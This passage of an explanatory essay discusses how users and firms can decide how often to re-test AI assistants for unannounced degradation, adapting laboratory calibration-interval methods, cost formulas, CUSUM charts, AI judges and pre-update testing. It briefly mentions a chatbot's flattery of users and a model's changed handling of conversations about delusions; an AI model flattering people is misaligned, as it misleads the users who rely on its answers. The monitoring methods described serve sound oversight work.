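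This would work, but slowly. Suppose she gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, the assistant gets 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23% of questions. If the assistant's accuracy drops to 70%, they will disagree on 38%. She would need about 60 questions for an 80% chance of noticing the difference, if she accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If she looked up the correct answers, she would need only about 13. So if she gives up her own reasoning, she loses a warning sign, but it is a weak one that a short test can replace.

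### A habit, or one reason among others

Quigley would replace Raz's strict deference to the law with a habit of obedience. With this habit, a person follows the law automatically until something makes her stop and think. The habit saves time, lets her act fluently and may reduce the influence of her biases, but she will sometimes miss a good reason to disobey.

For an AI assistant, the red lights might be a new version number, a high-stakes question, or an answer that contradicts something the user knows. But the assistant may become less accurate without setting off any of them. Lange argues that AI systems lack the signs by which people recognize a failing expert, such as hesitation and self-doubt. That claim is too strong for current chatbots, which often express doubt, but they won't necessarily express more of it when they become less accurate.

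Lange's alternative is to weigh an AI system's output alongside one's own reasons. This keeps people thinking, so they don't lose their expertise, and gives them grounds for overseeing the system. But users should still defer unless one of Lange's four exceptions applies, such as recurring errors. These exceptions work much like Quigley's red lights, and the main practical difference is that Lange's user keeps forming her own view.

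That can be expensive when the AI really is better. The table extends the earlier example, in which the translator gets 80% of questions right on her own:

| What she does | Assistant 95% accurate | Assistant 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the assistant | 95% | 70% |
| Overrules it at random in half of their disagreements | 87.5% | 75% |
| Always decides for herself | 80% | 80% |

Overruling the assistant half the time loses her 7.5 points while it is good and gains her 5 points once it has declined. She would come out ahead only if the assistant were in its worse state more than 60% of the time, even without counting the hours she spends working out her own answers. Overruling it this often is therefore a poor way to guard against a silent update.

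Lange doesn't recommend overruling at random. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would overrule a 95% accurate assistant only where she was more likely to be right than the assistant. The translator can do this when she knows a relevant fact the assistant has missed. On most other questions she should follow it, as she would have done by habit.

Lange's argument from the loss of expertise is better. Suppose the translator relies on her habit for years and her own accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. If the assistant's accuracy then drops to 70%, it is still better than she is, so under Raz's thesis she should keep following it. Yet she now gets fewer answers right than she did before she had an assistant. Working out an answer herself now and then would help prevent this.

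For most users, the best arrangement is probably the habit plus an occasional test on questions whose answers they know. This is close to how Nguyen's psychologist treats her memory. It gives up very little accuracy while the AI is good, and it doesn't depend on a red light to show that the AI has got worse.

### Relying on others to notice

Most users will never run such a test. If they think about the matter at all, they probably assume that they would have heard if something were wrong. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this kind of reasoning in *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011). It is often perfectly good. Nobody needs to search the news to be confident that an earthquake hasn't flattened Paris this morning. On Goldberg's account, hearing nothing is good evidence under four conditions:

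1. Some people in the community tend to report on such matters.
2. They would reliably discover the fact and make it public.
3. Enough time has passed for them to do so.
4. The person would have come across their report.

Obvious faults in a popular chatbot meet these conditions within days, as GPT-4o's flattery did, but subtler ones may not. Anthropic announced its 2025 server faults about a month after the first of them began, so a user who had heard of no problems by the second week had little evidence that nothing was wrong.

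The conditions also depend on the kind of fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update has damaged the assistant's tax answers. If the translator would have a 90% chance of hearing about such damage by now, hearing nothing lowers the risk to about 1%. If the damage affected only freelancers who have recently moved to Portugal, she might have just a 10% chance of hearing about it, and hearing nothing would lower the risk only to 9%. Both figures ignore false reports. She also can't rely on strangers to report changes in her own circumstances.

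Somebody has to check even popular systems. If all users assume that others would have noticed a problem, nobody checks, and the absence of reported problems is no longer evidence that there are none. In the autumn of 2025, GPT-5's reversal in conversations about delusions was discovered only because one tester had kept his results from August.

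## How often to check, by the methods used for measuring instruments

Laboratories have long had to decide how often to check their instruments. A scale that was accurate in January may be wrong by June without looking any different. To *calibrate* it, a technician weighs an object of known mass and records the error. Doing this every morning would take up much of the technician's time, but waiting ten years could spoil a decade of measurements.

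The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests initial calibration intervals in its *Good Measurement Practice for Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2019), such as 12 months for a balance or a digital thermometer and ten years for an 18-inch steel rule. NIST also wants a 99% chance that the most influential equipment is still accurate enough, and a 95% chance for less influential equipment. A laboratory may lengthen an interval if its records show that the equipment is stable, but not because it is short of money or staff.

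### Four ways to set the interval

Two international bodies, one for accrediting laboratories (ILAC) and one for legal measurement (OIML), publish a joint guideline on the subject. ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007) advise against choosing an interval by intuition and never reviewing it. Four of their methods have an obvious equivalent for AI:

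| Method | In a laboratory | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Lengthen the interval after a good result and shorten it after a bad one | Test after a month, and wait six weeks next time if it passes |
| Control chart | Plot the results over time and calculate how fast the instrument drifts | Plot a hospital model's calibration each month, and retest before it is likely to cross a limit |
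| Time in use | Calibrate after a set number of hours of use | Test after every 1,000 answers |
| Quick check in service | Test a few critical readings daily, and calibrate fully if one is off | Ask ten fixed questions every morning, and run the full test if the score drops |

The staircase method takes little effort, but it works best for instruments that drift slowly. A scale that is off by half the permitted error will probably stay within the limit for a while. A language model can get a perfect score the day before its provider replaces it, so passing a check is weaker evidence for a model than for a scale that the user can wait longer next time.

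A careless rule for adjusting the interval between checks will stretch it too far. Suppose harmful changes occur about once every 200 days, and a user lengthens the interval by 20% after each pass and halves it after each failure. The interval will settle at around 47 days, at which point about one check in five finds a problem. That may be far too long if an undetected change does serious harm each day. ILAC and OIML warn against taking the interval to extremes, because a laboratory that discovers a bad instrument late may have to withdraw many certificates.

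*Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022), the Cuban standards office's translation of the current edition, says that the control chart method doesn't suit equipment that does not drift. The method should suit the hospital models whose calibration worsened over many months, but it is of little use for a chatbot that changes overnight. Counting time in use fails for instruments that deteriorate in storage, and it would also miss changes that a provider makes to an AI system while nobody is using it.

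The guideline rates quick checks high for reliability and low for effort. Quick tests of whether a model has changed are checks of this kind. Choosing what to test is difficult, because an instrument may fail on something that the quick check doesn't measure. The checking device can also drift, so the 2022 edition says it needs its own recalibration interval.

### The basic trade-off

Suppose an accountancy firm uses an AI system to answer its clients' tax questions, and makes three estimates:

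- A check costs c = $200, mostly in staff time.
- Harmful changes that nobody announces arrive at random, at a rate of λ = 0.005 a day, or one every 200 days on average.
- Each harmful change costs L = $800 a day in corrections and refunds until the firm finds it.

If the firm checks every T days, it spends c/T a day on checks. A harmful change is about equally likely to arrive at any time between two checks, so on average the firm takes T/2 days to find it, a result also given in *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*. Each change therefore costs L × T/2, and λ changes arrive per day:

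cost per day = c/T + λLT/2

Checking less often reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2c / (λL))

For this firm, T is √(400/4), or 10 days. It spends $20 a day on checks and loses $20 a day to changes it hasn't found yet, $40 in all. If relying on the AI gains the firm less than $40 a day, it should not rely on it. No other schedule would help, because this is the cheapest one:

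| Check every | Checks, per day | Undetected changes, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | $200 | $2 | $202 |
| 5 days | $40 | $10 | $50 |
| 10 days | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| 20 days | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| 30 days | $7 | $60 | $67 |

The same trade-off arises with machinery. Kaio and Osaki (1988) credit the best-known solution to Barlow and colleagues, whose method allows for machines that become more likely to fail as they age.

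The table also shows that the exact interval matters little. Checking twice or half as often as the ideal adds only 25% to the cost. Engineers who train large AI models use the same formula to decide how often to save their progress, because a crash destroys all the work since the last save. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies it to a training run on a cluster of 504 chips. In one phase, the engineers saved at 1.4 times the ideal interval, and saves and crashes took an estimated 1.82% of training time, against a minimum of 1.72%. In the longest phase, they saved at three times the ideal interval, and the estimate was 2.20%, against a minimum of about 1.3%.

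A firm that needs the AI only briefly may not have to recheck it. One check halfway through a job halves the expected loss, but with these figures that saves less than $200 if the job lasts two weeks or less. The firm should still test the system before the job starts.

Under the formula, the best interval also depends on use. If the firm asks four times as many questions, a harmful change costs four times as much per day, and the best interval halves to five days. The firm then gets twice as many answers between checks. In a busy season, it would therefore check too rarely if it kept to a fixed number of days, and too often if it kept to a fixed number of answers.

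### How a record fades

The same arrival rate shows how quickly an old test result loses its value:

chance of no harmful change in t days = e^(−λt)

At 0.005 a day, the chance is 95% after 10 days, 61% after 100 days and 16% after a year.

The ten-day interval happens to meet NIST's 95% target. Meeting the 99% target would require a check every two days, at a total cost of $104 a day. A firm that wants that much assurance needs either a much cheaper check or a system that changes less often.

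### Checks that miss changes

The calculation so far assumes that checks always catch harmful changes. If a check catches only half of them, a change lasts T/2 days on average until the next check, and another T days on average because checks can miss it, for an average delay of 1.5T. The best interval then falls to about 6 days, and the cost rises to about $69 a day. If the firm gains $50 a day from the AI, it is worth using with the reliable check but not with the poor one.

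This assumes that a check which misses a change today has an even chance of catching it next time. That is reasonable if the firm asks different questions each time. But if none of its questions concern foreign income, it will miss a fault there every time, and checking more often will only cost more. Asking about a wider range of subjects would work better.

### How many questions to ask

The number of questions depends on how small a fall in accuracy the firm wants to detect. Suppose the system has been right 95% of the time, and the firm wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual approximate formula is:

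n = ((1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.95 − 0.90))²

This comes to about 150 questions. If an employee who costs $40 an hour takes two minutes to mark each answer, the check costs $200. Detecting a fall to 94% would take about 3,100 questions and over 100 hours of marking, so the firm probably has to accept that it won't notice such a small fall.

The 150 questions are enough only if the firm already knows the old accuracy well. If it has to estimate the old accuracy from a test of the same size, it needs about 340 questions in each test.

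A check that catches 80% of harmful changes is best made about every eight days, or about 45 times a year, at a total cost of $49 a day. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the firm can expect about two false alarms a year, slightly more than the number of real harmful changes. The firm should therefore investigate an alarm before it stops using the system. If an investigation costs $1,000, false alarms add an average of $50 to the cost of each check.

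### Adding up the evidence every day

The firm could instead mark 15 answers a day, which costs the same as marking 150 every ten days. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, combines the results as they come in. To watch for a fall from 95% to 90%, the firm could use these rules:

1. Start with a score of zero.
2. Add 13 for each wrong answer and subtract 1 for each right one, but never let the score go below zero.
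3. Investigate when the score reaches 70.

A wrong answer adds 13 points to the score and a right answer subtracts only 1, because wrong answers are better evidence of a decline. A system that is 90% accurate gives twice as many wrong answers as one that is 95% accurate, but only about 5% fewer right ones. At 95% accuracy, the score falls by 0.3 per answer on average (0.05 × 13 − 0.95), and since it can't go below zero, it stays near zero most of the time. At 90% accuracy, it rises by 0.4 per answer on average. Six wrong answers would set off the alarm if they came close together, but not if they were spread evenly over 200 answers.

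This chart would take about 140 answers, or nine days, to detect a fall to 90%, while testing 150 answers every ten days would take seven or eight days on average. But the chart would detect a larger fall, to 80%, in under three days, compared with about five for the ten-day test. Both would raise a false alarm roughly every six months.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. *KAISEN* (2026) tried three thresholds on a chart that tracks gaps in how clinical risk models treat different groups of patients, and recommends no default. It advises choosing a threshold by weighing the clinical harm of delay against the work of reviewing false alarms, using data from the patients the model will serve. A threshold that worked at one hospital may give many more false alarms at another where results vary more.

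### Who marks the answers

Most of the work in checking an AI is marking its answers, and professionals often resist doing it. Radiologists asked to verify an AI tool's results as they work may object or fail to comply, according to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), which explores using several language models instead. A language model that grades another system's answers is called an *AI judge*.

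A judge can make frequent checks affordable, but it misses some kinds of error. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of eight judge designs on clinical notes. The judges were good at noticing added or altered facts but did little better than chance at noticing missing ones. An AI system that had begun to leave out warnings could therefore keep getting good marks.

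The judge can also change, as a laboratory's quick-check device can. A silent update can alter the judge's marks, and so can a new instruction. In an audit of three commercial systems that write clinical notes, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

To find out whether the judge has changed, the firm can keep some old answers that people have marked and have the judge mark them again from time to time. If the marks differ by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed. If the marks for the old answers stay the same while those for new answers fall, the likely cause is the AI system or the kind of question clients are asking. *Who Drifted* (2026) makes this a continuous statistical test. It warns that the human marks need refreshing too, since people's standards can change.

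Old answers can't show how well the judge handles new kinds of questions, so Abou Mrad and colleagues would also have clinicians review a random sample of recent cases. They would use a cumulative-sum chart to track how often the clinicians and the judge disagree. This would be far less work than having clinicians mark everything, but nobody has yet shown how well it works in practice.

### Checking when something happens

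A provider's notice, a set of specific complaints or a new tax law can prompt a check. If these prompted checks catch three-quarters of harmful changes immediately, the calendar checks need to catch only the rest. The best interval between calendar checks then doubles from 10 days to 20, and their share of the cost falls from $40 a day to $20.

If a trigger occurs once a month and each triggered check costs $200, these checks add about $7 a day, for a total of $27. Weekly triggers add about $29 a day, and the total of $49 is higher than with calendar checks alone. With these figures, triggers are worth acting on only if they occur less than once every ten days. OpenAI's configuration codes changed far more often than that, so they would be a poor trigger for a full test, though they could prompt a much cheaper one.

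The firm still needs scheduled checks to catch changes that don't set off a trigger. Laboratories combine scheduled and triggered checks. NIST's *Good Laboratory Practice for Periodic Recalibration of State Standards* (2019) calls for recalibration at regular intervals and also whenever control charts or comparisons with other laboratories look questionable.

Industrial experience suggests that triggers can save many inspections. In *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024), inspecting machine tools according to their predicted risk took five inspections instead of ten and cut monitoring costs by 37%. But gradual tool wear is easier to predict than a provider's next update. Simple rules may also be good enough. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that for a single part of a structure, inspecting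 at fixed intervals or whenever risk reaches a fixed level costs about as much as the mathematically best plan.

### Testing an update before adopting it

A firm that can stay on a pinned version would do better to test each new version before switching. If the update is harmful, the firm loses only the cost of the test. Testing one update a month would cost about $7 a day. The firm would still need occasional checks for changes that pinning doesn't prevent, such as server faults and new tax laws.

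*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a way for companies to organize such tests. The company writes down what the model must do in measurable terms, then groups its test questions by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately. If any group falls below its minimum score, the company reviews the update before adopting it. For example, a tool that writes code might need to pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted output every time and have no security faults.

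Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 prompts and seven Claude models. The models' database and login code was largely stable across versions, but their formatted output often changed in ways that could break a program. One function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. The researchers took this as a sign of an unannounced change. Chance explains it at least as well, since they also found that code from the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another.

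This variation makes absolute requirements awkward. A model that formats 99.5% of its answers correctly has a 39% chance of making at least one formatting mistake in 100 answers, so a rule requiring perfection would often reject it. But 100 answers without a security fault show only that the fault rate is probably below 3%. Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition and acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for choosing them.

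The test also has to measure what users need. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a prompt that reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, according to an AI judge, but also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They recommend comparing the old and new versions on cases not used to develop the update, with assessors who don't know which version they are marking.

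### Sharing the cost

Many users rely on the same model, so they could share a check. If 100 similar firms split its $200 cost, each pays $2. The best interval between checks then falls to one day, and each firm's total cost falls from $40 a day to $4. The saving could make AI worthwhile for firms that gain too little from it to pay for their own checks.

But the shared check finds only the changes that affect everyone. Suppose half of the harmful changes come from the model and half from a firm's own clients, settings or software. The shared check costs each firm about $3 a day, including the losses before it finds a problem. The other changes cost $28 a day when the firm runs its own checks every 14 days. The total is $31 a day, so the firm saves $9 a day rather than $36.

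Laboratories share information about their instruments, and ILAC and OIML suggest using data on identical instruments to set their calibration intervals together. AI users have more difficulty telling whether they are using the same model, since two people on different ChatGPT plans may be using different models under one name. A shared test should therefore record the exact version, the settings and how the model was accessed, so that each firm can tell whether the result applies to it.

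### Where the formula fails

**The firm doesn't know how often harmful changes occur.** If there were one every 200 days, it would see about two a year. But seeing two in a year is consistent with a true rate of anything from one every four years to seven a year, so the best interval between checks could be anywhere from 5 to 27 days. The statistician Hari K. Iyer proposed estimating the rate and adjusting the interval as results come in, and found that this worked well in simulations. An AI user could do the same, but harmful changes are so rare that it would take years. A poor estimate raises costs only moderately, though. If the true rate is four times what the firm thinks, checking every ten days costs 25% more than the best schedule would.

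The decision whether to use the AI at all is more sensitive to an error in the rate. If the true rate is four times the estimate, even the best schedule costs $80 a day. A firm that gains $60 a day from the AI would then be losing money while believing it made a profit.

**Changes come in clusters.** The formula assumes that a harmful change is equally likely on any day, but one change often leads to more. When Anthropic removed a workaround in 2025, for example, it exposed a compiler error. The firm should check more often after a major update and less often once results have been steady for a while. Laboratories also check new equipment more often at first. NIST recommends checking a new liquid-in-glass thermometer at the freezing point of water at least once a month for its first six months.

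**Test questions become less useful over time.** The 150 questions may no longer resemble what clients ask, and if they become public, a provider may train on them. The firm can also make the scores less reliable by using the questions to guide improvements. Suppose it tests 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, that score will typically be 94% or 95% by luck. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that rotating the questions doesn't solve this if the results still guide revisions. The firm should keep a separate set for deciding whether to adopt an update, and regularly add questions from its recent work.

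A tax firm can make up for many bad answers with refunds if it has kept a record of what it told each client. If it gives 40 answers a day and checks the system every ten days, a failed check means reviewing up to 400 answers, or more if an earlier check missed the fault. But no later check can undo the harm if a pregnant woman takes a dangerous medicine, so users should confirm answers to questions like that before acting on them, however recently the system passed a test.
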